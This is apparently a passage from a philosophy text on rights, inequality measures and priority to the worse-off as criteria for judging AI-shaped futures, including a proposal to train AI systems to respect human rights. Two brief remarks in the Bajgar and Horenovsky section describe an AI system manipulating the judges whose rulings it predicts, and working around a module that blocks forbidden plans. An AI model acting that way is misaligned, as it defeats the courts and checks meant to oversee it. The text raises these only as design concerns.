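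Suppose a city uses an AI system to identify residents who seem likely to commit assault, and holds each of them for a month without trial. For every innocent person it detains, the programme prevents ten serious assaults. The ten people spared gain more than the detainee loses, so the programme increases total welfare. But their safety does not compensate him for the lost month, and he has done nothing to make himself liable to this harm.

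A follower of Harsanyi can answer that if nobody knows beforehand whom the system will pick, each resident trades a small risk of detention for a larger cut in the risk of assault, so the programme improves everyone's prospects. This argument holds only to the extent that residents share the risk of detention equally. A system trained on arrest records will pick some residents far more often than others, and the trade is a bad one for those who can foresee this. Even if the risks were equal, the fact that a resident would have accepted the trade does not mean that he did.

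The separateness of persons does not by itself establish rights. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) recall in *Artificial Persons* that Rawls rejected utilitarianism partly for its failure to "take seriously the distinction between persons". He went on to defend principles for sharing out income as well as liberties. A defender of rights must also claim that each person has certain things, such as life, bodily freedom and a say in government, which others may not take without consent, however much good it would do.

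### Constraints and goals

Nozick understood rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do rather than give the agent a goal to maximise. In *Rights and Agency* (1982), Sen proposed an alternative that he called a goal rights system. It counts the fulfilment and violation of rights among the things that make an outcome good or bad, and judges actions partly by the outcomes they produce.

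Treating rights as side constraints and treating them as goals can lead to different judgments about future D, which has the highest sum, product and minimum but strips one group of its political rights. Suppose a government could bring about D by disenfranchising that group, and that if it refuses, the owners of the AI systems will seize power and disenfranchise two groups. A side constraint forbids the government to act, but an assessor who wants as few violations as possible would tell it to go ahead. Now suppose instead that the group loses its vote because election software fails, through nobody's fault. No one has violated a constraint, but on Sen's view the outcome is still worse and others have a reason to repair it. If rights are goals, other goals can also outweigh them. D's sum is 130 and A's is 123, so an assessor who deducts 5 from D for the lost rights still ranks D first, while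 one who deducts 10 ranks A first.

Sen's own example supports treating rights as goals rather than strict constraints. Donna learns that a racist gang plans to beat up her friend Ali, and she has to break into Charles's room to find out where to warn him. A strict constraint protecting Charles's privacy would stop her from warning Ali. Most people would want Donna to break in.

Defenders of constraints have to explain why an agent who thinks violations are so bad should not commit one to prevent several. The philosopher Frances Kamm answered that if others may kill one person to prevent five killings, then nobody, including the five, has the status of someone whom others may not use in that way. The difference between minimising violations and never committing them also matters in AI design, because a system built to minimise assaults across a city would have a reason to watch everybody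 all the time, while one built never to assault anyone would not.

A designer who treats rights as one goal among several must give them a weight, and any finite weight sets a price. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, examines a simulation that compares a computational planner with two kinds of market in invented economies of 150 sectors. The program scores each result on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet essential demand, inequality, environmental burden and rights violations, and combines them as

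L = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₁c₁₁

where each c is a loss, each w is its weight, and a lower L is better. In a simulated fuel shortage, the planner left an average of 7.7% of demand unmet in essential sectors and the ordinary market 78.1%. Their overall losses were 0.106 and 0.303. Suppose the planner had achieved this through forced labour, with a rights score of 1, taken as the worst possible, and a weight of 0.12. Its loss would rise to 0.226, and it would still beat the market easily.

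The simulation could not show this, because the program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. The stress test searched for conditions under which the planner would fail, but it too applied its heavy penalty for rights violations to a number that was always zero. Fernández Salguero proposes discarding every outcome that crosses a constitutional threshold and comparing only the rest by welfare. That removes D, and a welfare criterion then ranks A, B and C. The simulation is weak evidence about planning, since its data are synthetic and about two fifths of the sectors in a typical world had no firms. The problem with the weighted sum comes from its arithmetic, so it would remain in a better simulation.

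### Claims that do not rest on feeling

A utilitarian gives more to whoever feels more, but Rawls held that the weight of a citizen's claim does not depend on how strongly they want something. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use this part of his theory to argue that an AI system without feelings could have claims of its own.

In Rawls's political conception of the person, anyone with two "moral powers" is a full and equal member of society. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation and acting on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile. Rawls called anyone with both powers a "self-authenticating" source of valid claims, meaning that their demands on public institutions count without proof that satisfying them would feel good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power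 requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They don't think present AI systems have the two powers, and they expect future systems to acquire them only if developers deliberately build them that way.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to the obvious response of adding sentience to the requirements. They argue that reasonable people disagree about what sentience is, that no human could prove their own sentience to a determined sceptic, and that testing people's inner lives before granting them equal standing would insult them. They make a similar objection to adding up welfare. A state would have to rank the contents of citizens' minds to decide whether one person's wish for a nature reserve outweighs another's equally strong wish for a golf course, and they think a liberal state should not do this.

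If this is right, a super-beneficiary cannot claim everyone's resources on the basis of its intense pleasure. The argument is less helpful against a mind that copies itself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes an entity should have if it can split into identical duplicates and merge them again, and they conclude that principles written for humans will not carry over unchanged. The argument also depends on accepting Rawls's kind of liberalism. Someone who believes that nothing can go well or badly for a being without experience will reply that such a system cannot be wronged. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a state should not base its laws on that belief while reasonable citizens disagree about it, but they do not refute the belief itself.

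### Negative rights as limits on AI systems

Most work on AI and rights concerns the rights of humans. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that every civilian AI system should respect a core list of negative human rights, such as the rights to life, property and security of the person, and the right not to be tortured. Negative rights protect their holders from interference, unlike positive rights, which entitle them to something, such as schooling. An international convention would settle the full list. States could add to it as agreement grew, perhaps with a right not to be deceived by AI systems, and later with protections for animals or digital minds.

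Bajgar and Horenovsky leave out positive rights because the state is the natural provider of pensions and health care, and requiring every AI system to supply them makes little sense. They also think that governments can agree on negative rights more easily. Nearly every country already protects life and property, often through criminal law, and even authoritarian governments would not want AI systems violating rights on their streets. Unlike Nozick, they offer no moral argument for rights. Countries may accept the same list for different reasons, whether religious, ethical or political. This makes a treaty more likely but limits what it can protect, because a list that authoritarian governments would sign might well omit the political rights that one group loses in D.

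To give abstract rights a definite meaning, the proposal relies on judges. A behaviour complies with human rights if a designated system of courts or commissions would rule that it does. The same authors' shorter statement, Verfassungsblog's *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (2022), takes the European Court of Human Rights as its model, because that court applies a vaguely worded convention to a particular case and finds either a violation or none. An AI system would learn to predict such rulings before it acts:

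1. It describes its plan and the circumstances in a form that a trained model can read.
2. The model estimates how likely the plan is to violate a right and how serious the violation would be, and combines the two into an expected penalty.
3. The system drops any plan whose expected penalty exceeds a set limit. For the remaining plans, it subtracts the penalty from the reward it expects for its task.
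4. If it is unsure, it chooses an option that it knows to be permissible, does nothing where that is safe, or asks a human.

Developers could train the model on statutes, human feedback and case law, including the European Court's more than 60,000 judgments. Bajgar and Horenovsky want the system to learn its task and its limits together. If a separate module blocked forbidden plans, the rest of the system would have an incentive to find ways around it.

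The penalty has to be large enough that no success at the task can make up for it. Let R be the largest reward the task can bring, and p the chance of a violation at which even that reward should not be enough. The penalty must be R/p. The paper gives this formula but describes p as the probability of respecting the right, which would make the penalty far too small. If R is 100 and p is 1 in 10,000, the penalty is 1,000,000. A plan with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation then has an expected penalty of 100, which cancels the entire reward. But a plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance has an expected penalty of only 10, and the system will choose it if it earns over 10 more than a risk-free alternative. The system therefore trades the risk of a violation against reward when that risk is below p, and the right acts as a constraint only above p.

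The formula also needs a reward with an upper bound, and capping an unlimited goal changes how the system handles risk. Bajgar and Horenovsky imagine an owner who wants as many happy descendants as possible and prefers a 25% chance of 1,000 to a 50% chance of 100. If the capped scale gives 99 points for 1,000 descendants and 90 for 100, the system chooses the 50% chance of 100, because its expected score is 45 points rather than 24.75.

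Bajgar and Horenovsky also concede that a system that predicts how judges will rule has an incentive to manipulate them, which they call one of the main open challenges. They suggest letting later judges, with better AI tools, revise old rulings when deception comes to light. They acknowledge that negotiators might weaken the list of rights, that courts might take on too large a role in regulation, and that the constraints offer only limited protection against unpredicted harms that emerge from complex interactions with society. The constraints also don't tell a system what to aim for, so AI could violate no rights and still fail to do most of the good it could. Utilitarians would add that constraints can lower total welfare. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect that loss to be small, because few acceptable theories recommend futures with widespread rights violations.

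### Rights assessment in law

Under current law, people rather than AI systems predict how a system will affect rights. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess and price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harms those groups might suffer. They must also explain who will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then notify a public authority of the results.

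The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments delayed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Article 27 covers systems from that list, so its assessments start then too. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by campaign groups, warns that systems already on the market by that date may avoid the full obligations unless someone substantially modifies them.

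The amended law lets organisations reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessments they already carry out. EDRi accepts this where those assessments overlap with the rights assessment, though it fears that some organisations will skip the rest of it. A data protection assessment concentrates on the handling of personal data, but a system can damage rights without using personal data, for example through a badly designed automated procedure.

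The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join must identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council also published an optional assessment method called HUDERIA. Assessors study the setting in which a system will operate and consult the people it may affect. They then rate each possible harm by its severity, the number of people it would affect, its reversibility and its probability, and draw up a plan to reduce it.

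An analyst can add up harms and benefits without knowing who is harmed, whether they have had a say, or where they could complain. Both European procedures require her to find out. Article 27's list does not include the system's benefits, so a harm to one group stays on the record even if there is a large saving elsewhere. However, neither procedure creates a side constraint. Article 27 sets no level of harm at which an organisation must abandon its plans, and rating harms by gravity and probability is closer to Sen's goals than to Nozick's limits. The EU's bans come closer to constraints. From 2 December 2026, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains, nobody may market or use AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and a developer cannot avoid the ban by showing that users gain more than the victims lose.

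### When rights conflict

Critics object that rights conflict, so someone still has to weigh one against another. Nozick's account avoids much of this difficulty because it includes only rights against interference, and an agent can usually respect all of those at once by doing nothing. Positive rights conflict more easily, as when two patients are both entitled to the last hospital bed. But doing nothing can be unsafe for a machine that is already driving a car, and a system that moderates online posts may have to choose between one person's free speech and another's privacy.

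Bajgar and Horenovsky answer with a distinction from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Most rights are principles, which a court upholds as far as the facts and competing principles allow. A few, such as the ban on torture, are rules, which a court applies without weighing them against other considerations. When two rules conflict, the law specifies which one prevails, as self-defence prevails over the ban on killing. An AI system could learn both principles and rules from past decisions.

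This reply reintroduces weighing, but of fewer considerations. A judge who balances privacy against free speech need not count the advertising revenue that a disclosure would earn. But she may have to count national security, and a broad enough definition of the public interest would include total welfare. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore want rights to prevail by default, with exceptions only where the law defines them in advance or a legitimate public authority decides.

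### The problem of risk

Any delivery robot on a pavement might knock someone down. If the right to bodily safety forbids every chance of injury, nobody may operate the robot or drive a car. Nozick raised this difficulty himself and found no easy way to separate the risks that rights permit from those they forbid.

Bajgar and Horenovsky would allow risks below an extremely low but nonzero threshold. They note that Americans tolerate about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 registered vehicles, and they think advanced AI systems might be far safer than that. They also make their penalty finite, so that a system can include it in ordinary calculations of risk. Courts similarly punish every violation of an absolute right, but the punishment has a definite size.

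A risk threshold for single acts does not limit the total harm from many of them. If a fleet of robots makes a billion trips a year, each with a one in a million chance of seriously injuring someone, its operator should expect about 1,000 serious injuries a year. In a 2006 version of this objection, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that two acts can each fall below the threshold but together exceed it, so the same rule permits each act and forbids doing both. Applying the threshold to the whole fleet removes the contradiction, but it makes the safety required of each trip depend on the fleet's size, so a company could relax the standard by splitting itself in two.

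In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a different test, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Someone who lives beside a test track and gets nothing from it therefore has a stronger complaint than a pedestrian who also receives deliveries, even if both are equally likely to be injured. This test fits the separateness of persons better than a numerical threshold alone does, because it depends on what the exposed person gets in return. It also explains what is wrong with accepting near-certain extinction for a tiny chance of a near-best future, since hardly anyone alive would benefit from that gamble. But it gives no precise limit that an engineer could program, so in practice a designer would also need a threshold.

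### Two readers and one book

Sen's proof about Prude and Lewd, from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), raises a different problem: respecting even a little liberty can mean rejecting an outcome that everyone prefers. The two men rank the possible fates of the novel as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
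| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen's condition of minimal liberty gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. Here each man decides whether he reads the book or nobody does. Their two choices and the Pareto principle produce the circle described earlier, in which "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads", "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads", and "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

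The clash can arise even when the two men's choices have no outcome in common. Suppose there are four outcomes, w, x, y and z. The first man decides between x and y, and the second between z and w. From best to worst, the first ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Respecting their rights puts x above y and z above w. Both men prefer w to x and y to z, so the ranking again runs in a circle, with w above x, x above y, y above z and z above w.

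Nozick replied that people settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that any social ranking applies only to what is left. Rights therefore do not determine how outcomes are ranked. Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, and the contradiction disappears because no circular ranking arises. But both men would still prefer that Prude had read the book instead.

Prude and Lewd could remove the loss by agreeing that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Sen doubted that this would protect liberty, because someone would have to check that Prude was really reading. AI agents that negotiate and monitor on their users' behalf would make such contracts easier to enforce, which makes his worry more pressing. Sen preferred to limit the Pareto principle. Prude and Lewd agree only because each has wishes about what the other reads, and an assessor can reasonably disregard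 such wishes when judging a private choice. This answer is convincing for novels but less so for D, where every group is better off in its own life than in B or C. A defender of rights who rejects D has to admit that protecting rights deprives people of something they have good reason to want.

### Where rights give way

Most defenders of rights would break a promise of privacy to save a city. Nozick left open whether an agent may break a constraint to avert "catastrophic moral horror". Others accept a threshold: an agent may not violate a right to get a better result unless the harm at stake is large enough, and beyond that point consequences determine what the agent should do. This threshold is set by the size of the harm, while Bajgar and Horenovsky's is set by probability. Some AI laws also define catastrophe by deaths and dollars, but they do so to set developers' duties, not to decide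 when rights lapse.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in 2000 that any such threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, an official may not torture a prisoner to save 999 people but may do so to save 1,000. Defenders can reply that useful lines are often arbitrary at the margin, as the voting age is, and that the threshold can rise with the gravity of the violation. Far fewer lives would then need to be at stake to justify reading someone's messages than to justify torturing him. These replies make a threshold easier to accept, but they do not settle where it should be for any particular violation.

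Advanced AI creates a harder problem, because the possible catastrophes are enormous and their probabilities are very uncertain. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If expected deaths count towards a threshold of 1,000, an official could suspend almost any right by claiming that this would remove a one in a million risk of extinction, and the estimate would be hard to disprove. To prevent this, a defender of thresholds has to add conditions, for example that the catastrophe is likely on evidence others can check, that violating the right would probably avert it, and that no lesser violation would be enough.

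## Equality and priority to the worse-off

A rights criterion excludes future D but cannot rank A, B and C, which differ in how much welfare people have and in who has it. Many people would reject A because it leaves group 3 at a welfare level of 3 while group 1 is at 100. An egalitarian rejects it because some people are worse off than others. A prioritarian rejects it because what group 3 could have gained matters more than luxuries for group 1. A sufficientarian rejects it because group 3 does not have enough.

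These views often agree, so separating them takes a special case. Suppose a new AI system doubles group 1's welfare in C from 20 to 40 and leaves the other groups at 18 and 16. An egalitarian thinks the change is worse in one respect, because the gap has grown. A prioritarian thinks it is an improvement, though a smaller one than if group 3 had gained the same amount. A sufficientarian who thinks 15 is enough considers the change unimportant.

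Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, uses an analogy to distinguish prioritarians from egalitarians. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, prioritarians give priority to people according to how badly off they are in absolute terms, regardless of how well off others are.

Parfit also divides egalitarians into two kinds. *Telic* egalitarians think inequality makes an outcome worse, wherever it occurs and whatever caused it. *Deontic* egalitarians object only to injustice in how people produced or maintained it. He imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other, one at 100 and the other at 200. A telic egalitarian can prefer a world where everyone is at 140, but a deontic egalitarian sees no wrongdoing to object to. Some deontic views also limit equal shares to people who helped produce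 the goods. Under such a view, workers fully replaced by AI might have no claim to what it produced.

### The levelling-down objection

If a solar storm wrecks the data centres in future A, groups 1 and 2 fall to 3, the level group 3 is already at. Everyone is now equal, so a telic egalitarian has to say that the storm made things better in one respect, although it helped nobody. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. In his harsher example, someone removes the eyes of the sighted without giving them to the blind.

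The objection is to the claim that the storm was good in any respect, so it does not answer the objection to say that equality is only one value among several and that the storm was a disaster on balance. Parfit (2012) later added that a moral theory can be implausible because of which facts it treats as making outcomes better or worse, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable. The priority view avoids this difficulty because it implies that the storm, from which nobody gained, made nothing better.

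Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, defends the egalitarian by attacking an assumption that he calls the Slogan: one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if there is nobody for whom it is worse. He offers two main counterexamples:

- A generation can have children now and use up its resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Different children will be born in each case. The children of the wasteful policy have poorer lives, but they would not otherwise have existed, so the policy is worse for none of them. Most people still think it the worse policy.
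- In one afterlife saints fare better than sinners. In another the saints fare just as well as before, but the sinners fare better still. Nobody has lost anything, and many people would nevertheless see an injustice, even if the saints never found out or did not mind.

Both cases give good reason to doubt the Slogan, but neither shows that inequality can be bad without being bad for anyone. A critic can accept that sinners should not prosper more than saints and still see nothing good in the storm. Temkin's positive argument is that it is unfair for some to be worse off through no fault of their own, and that unfairness is bad. His essay offers little to persuade someone who does not already believe this.

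Temkin also argues, following the philosopher Ingmar Persson, that prioritarians have no right to appeal to the spirit of the Slogan. They think a benefit to a worse-off person is better than an equal benefit to a better-off one, so part of the improvement is not an improvement *for* anybody. This is correct, but the priority view still departs less from the Slogan than telic egalitarianism does, because every change it counts as an improvement benefits at least one person.

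### Having enough

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, rejects equality because of the levelling-down objection and also criticizes the priority view. The priority view still favours the worse-off when everyone is well off, so it can put a small treat for a millionaire before a larger one for a billionaire. A sufficiency view avoids this by giving special concern only to people below some threshold.

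The ranking then depends on where the line is set. One simple rule ranks outcomes by the total shortfall below the line. With the line at 10, B and C tie at zero and A has a shortfall of 7. With the line at 15, only C has no shortfall. With the line at 25, B comes first with 13, against 21 for C and 27 for A, because everyone in C falls short, while in B only group 3 does. A line set by biological need would stay the same as AI made a society richer, while a line set by what is normal in that society would rise. The view also needs a second principle to break ties, such as the one between B and C when the line is at 10.

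### One formula from the sum to the minimum

The priority view doesn't say how much extra weight the worse-off should get, and Parfit thinks people can only use their judgement. Economists express that judgement as a number. If w is a person's or group's welfare, the formula is

W = Σ w^(1−g) / (1−g)

where Σ means adding across everyone, and g is the aversion to inequality. At g = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so W is the sum of the logarithms of w instead. All the welfare levels must be above zero.

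A small gain is weighted in proportion to 1/w^g. At g = 0 every gain has equal weight, and W is the plain sum. At g = 1 a unit for group 3 in A counts 33 times as much as a unit for group 1, and the ranking matches the Nash product, because adding the logarithms of the levels gives the same ranking as multiplying the levels. As g rises further, the lowest level dominates the total. At g = 4 group 3 accounts for 92% of the total for B, and as g goes to infinity the ranking approaches maximin.

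The values of W for different g are on different scales, so the table gives each one as an *equal level*, the welfare that would produce the same W if everyone had it. Within a row, the future with the highest equal level also has the highest W.

| g | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **41.0** | 27.3 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | **29.2** | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| 0.75 | 23.3 | **25.1** | 17.9 |
| 1 | 18.2 | **24.3** | 17.9 |
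| 2 | 7.6 | **21.2** | 17.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 | **18.6** | 17.8 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 16.8 | **17.7** |
| Infinity | 3 | 12 | **16** |

B overtakes A at about g = 0.66, and C overtakes B at about 3.4. Two prioritarians can therefore disagree about A and B as sharply as a utilitarian and a prioritarian would. Their disagreement over B and C is less serious at moderate values of g, since B ranks above C across a wide range. Future D ranks first at every value of g, so no degree of concern for the worse-off can substitute for a political right. Any g above zero conflicts with Harsanyi's conditions, as adding square roots did in the example of the two AI policies.

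### What an inequality index assumes

Official statistics usually report inequality as a single number. The British economist Tony Atkinson argued in 1970 that any such number involves a value judgment. *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) traces the argument back to Hugh Dalton, who in 1920 proposed judging an income distribution by the welfare it produced. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini objected that he and his colleagues were measuring the inequality of incomes, not of welfare. Atkinson was also interested in incomes, but he held that "some concept of social welfare" underlies any measure of their inequality. To say which of two distributions is more unequal, a statistician has to decide how much a gap near the bottom matters compared with a gap near the top.

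Atkinson made that decision explicit. He applied the formula above to incomes and found the income that, if everyone received it, would be as good as the actual distribution. His index is

I = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent income / average income)

Suppose one person earns $10,000 and another $40,000, an average of $25,000. With an inequality aversion of 1, the equivalent income is the geometric mean, $20,000, and the index is 0.20. An assessor with this aversion would give up a fifth of total income to have the rest shared equally. For the same incomes, the index is 0.10 with an aversion of 0.5 and 0.36 with an aversion of 2.

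The choice can also reverse the ranking of two countries. In country X, an owner of AI systems earns $40,000 and two workers earn $10,000 each. In country Y, two people earn $27,500 each and a third, who lost her job to AI, has $5,000. Average income is $20,000 in both.

| Aversion | Index for X | Index for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Y is more equal than X at low inequality aversion and less equal at high aversion. The Gini index, which most official reports use, is 0.33 for X and 0.25 for Y, so by this measure Y is more equal. The index has no visible parameter, but Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, points out that it corresponds to a welfare function that weights incomes by rank, with the smallest income weighted most. Someone who reports AI's effect on the Gini index has adopted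 those weights, probably without knowing it.

Atkinson suggested choosing the degree of inequality aversion by imagining a leaky bucket that carries money from a richer person to a poorer one. Creedy considers a richer person with twice the poorer person's income. At an aversion of 1, an assessor would approve of taking a dollar from the richer person if at least 50 cents reached the poorer one. At 0.2, at least 87 cents would have to arrive. If an AI boom raised Atkinson's inequality index from 0.25 to 0.30, average income would have to grow by about 7% for the assessor to judge the outcome as good as before.

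Because the index uses incomes, different moral views can lead to the same aversion. Someone who thinks welfare is the logarithm of income, and simply adds up welfare, will use an aversion of 1. So will someone who thinks welfare is the square root of income, and gives priority to the worse-off by adding up the logarithms of welfare.

The same arithmetic narrows the dispute between equality and priority. For a given g, each equal level in the table of futures is average welfare multiplied by 1 − I, where I is the index calculated on welfare. A prioritarian can read the result as a sum of weighted gains, and an egalitarian can read it as average welfare reduced for inequality. Both rank outcomes in the same order, and neither ever ranks the world after the solar storm above the one before it. The Levelling Down Objection therefore applies only to the reasons moderate egalitarians of this kind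 give for their rankings.

### When aversion depends on how well things are going

A fixed g also means that dividing every welfare level by ten does not change the ranking. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, reject this by analogy with medical triage. Doctors in normal times tend to treat the sickest first, whereas crisis guidelines, such as those New York State adopted in 2015, give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive because of them. Echenique and colleagues argue that inequality is acceptable when survival requires it but not in times of abundance. Their paper concerns welfare, not income, and its medical example uses survival probabilities, which it treats as comparable between patients.

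The rule depends on the level of welfare, which itself depends on the rule. Suppose a weak patient has a 10% chance of survival, a strong patient has a 50% chance, and a ventilator would double the chance of whoever gets it. A planner measures welfare by the average chance in a crisis, when welfare is below 0.4, and by the lowest chance otherwise. If the planner uses the average, the strong patient gets the ventilator and welfare is 0.55, which is too high for the average to apply. If the planner uses the lowest chance, the weak patient gets it and welfare is 0.2, which is too low for that rule to apply.

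Echenique and colleagues solve this by requiring that the welfare level used to choose the rule be the same one that the rule produces. In their simplest version, the weight on the worst-off equals the welfare level v itself:

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum

which gives v = average / (1 + average − minimum).

Suppose there are ventilators for 60% of patients, with the same survival chances as before. If 10% of patients are weak, v is 0.474 when they are treated first and 0.458 when the strong are, so the weak get priority. If 30% are weak, the values are 0.412 and 0.430, so the strong get priority.

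That matches triage practice, but it is weak evidence that aversion to inequality should vary. A planner who always gave 55% of the weight to the average and 45% to the minimum would make the same two choices. When there are too few ventilators to treat all the weak patients, the minimum is 10% whatever she does, so any fixed weight on the average favours the strong. The mathematics shows that a varying criterion can be consistent, but the case for adopting one rests on the judgement about survival and abundance.

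Echenique and colleagues also describe the reverse pattern, in which concern for the worst-off falls as welfare rises. In the starkest version, the planner judges a future by its minimum welfare until the worst-off reach a threshold, and by its average welfare after that. This resembles a sufficiency view with a utilitarian tie-breaker. The planner picks A if the threshold is 2, B if it is 10 and C if it is 15. With the threshold at 10, lifting group 3 in A from just below the threshold to just above it would raise A's value from about 10 to about 43. If advanced AI makes a society much richer, the worst-off receive ever more priority under the triage pattern and less under the reverse pattern.

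### How the gains from AI may be divided

Economic studies of advanced AI mostly forecast income, wages or wealth, without specifying how to weigh gains to different people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models output and wages as machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Wages may rise indefinitely if some tasks always remain too complex to automate, but if machines eventually do everything, wages collapse and income goes to the owners of capital. The model doesn't measure welfare or penalise inequality. Judging its scenarios by output gives every dollar equal weight, while judging them by wages counts only income from work, which exaggerates workers' losses if they also own shares or receive transfers.

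Whether AI appears to raise or lower inequality can depend on what a study measures. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Emma Rockall, Marina Mendes Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli, 2025), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing highly paid workers. But it could also increase wealth inequality, because those workers own more capital and would benefit from higher returns on it. Neither result concerns welfare, and readers must decide how to weigh a narrower spread of wages against a wider spread of wealth.

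Another IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues, estimated that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. It measured national income and did not give extra weight to poor countries' gains. Suppose income per head rises by 4% from $50,000 in a rich country and by 2% from $1,000 in a poor one. The gains are $2,000 and $20. At an aversion of 1, the rich person's gain counts about twice as much as the poor person's, and at 2 the poor person's counts about 25 times as much. The change is an improvement at every value because everyone gains. A telic egalitarian would still consider the wider gap bad in itself, while a prioritarian would object only that the same technology could have done more for the poor.

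## Maximin: judging an outcome by its worst-off

As aversion to inequality grows without limit, the priority view's ranking approaches maximin, which ranks future C above A and B. Under maximin, no gain to anyone else, however large, can make up for any loss to the worst-off. The best-known argument for a rule of this kind comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what rules people would choose in their own interest if none of them knew who would end up badly off, so the argument does not depend on sympathy.

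### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls imagined a group of people, "the parties", who must agree on principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the parties know general facts about psychology, economics and the natural sciences, but nothing about their own characteristics or social circumstances. A party who doesn't know whether she owns a data centre or has lost her job to AI cannot choose rules to favour herself. Rawls gave the parties a list of the main conceptions of justice, including utilitarian ones, and asked which they would pick.

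He argued that they would pick two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that everyone has a fair opportunity to reach, and only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. That last requirement is the *difference principle*.

Rawls thought the parties would compare the worst position they could occupy under each option and choose the option whose worst position is best. He agreed that this is a poor way to make most decisions and thought it reasonable only under three conditions:

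- The chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
- She cares little about what she might gain above the minimum she can guarantee herself.
- The options she rejects could leave her in a position she could hardly accept.

Rawls thinks the parties' situation meets all three conditions. The veil of ignorance hides the odds of being rich or poor, the two principles guarantee liberty and a decent share, and a utilitarian society might sacrifice a minority's freedom to increase total welfare.

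These conditions count more clearly against A than in favour of C. If a welfare level of 3 is intolerable, a party has good reason to avoid A. But if 12 is tolerable, the third condition does not exclude B, and she would prefer C only if she cared very little about the chance of reaching 40 or 30. When Rawls later compared the difference principle with a rule that maximises average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, he relied on reciprocity instead. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls measured fair gains from an equal division, not from people's present holdings. If AI raises an owner from 90 to 100 and a worker from 2 to 3, both gain compared with today. But if an equal division would have given each of them 15, the owner has gained at the worker's expense compared with that division.

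### What the difference principle covers

Ranking A to D by minimum welfare is simpler than applying Rawls's principle. His principle applies to the *basic structure* of society, meaning its main institutions, such as the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy. It does not apply to individual choices, such as which patient a doctor should treat. It compares people's shares of primary goods such as income and wealth, not their welfare. The equal liberties also take priority over it, so Rawls would reject D, which takes away one group's political rights, even though D has the highest minimum welfare of the four futures.

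*Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that philosophers usually read Rawls's difference principle as leximin, which puts the single worst-off person first, whereas Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a whole disadvantaged group. One person's bad luck therefore cannot determine how a society ranks. But someone has to decide who belongs to the group, and a larger group allows more trade-offs among its members.

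### Harsanyi's equal chances

Harsanyi had used much the same thought experiment before Rawls and drawn the opposite conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, assumes that a person choosing between societies has the same chance of becoming each of their n members. Her expected utility is then

(1/n) × u₁ + (1/n) × u₂ + … + (1/n) × uₙ

which is the average utility of the society. A rational chooser who maximises expected utility picks the society with the highest average, so between A, B and C she picks A. This argument is separate from his aggregation theorem, which needs no veil.

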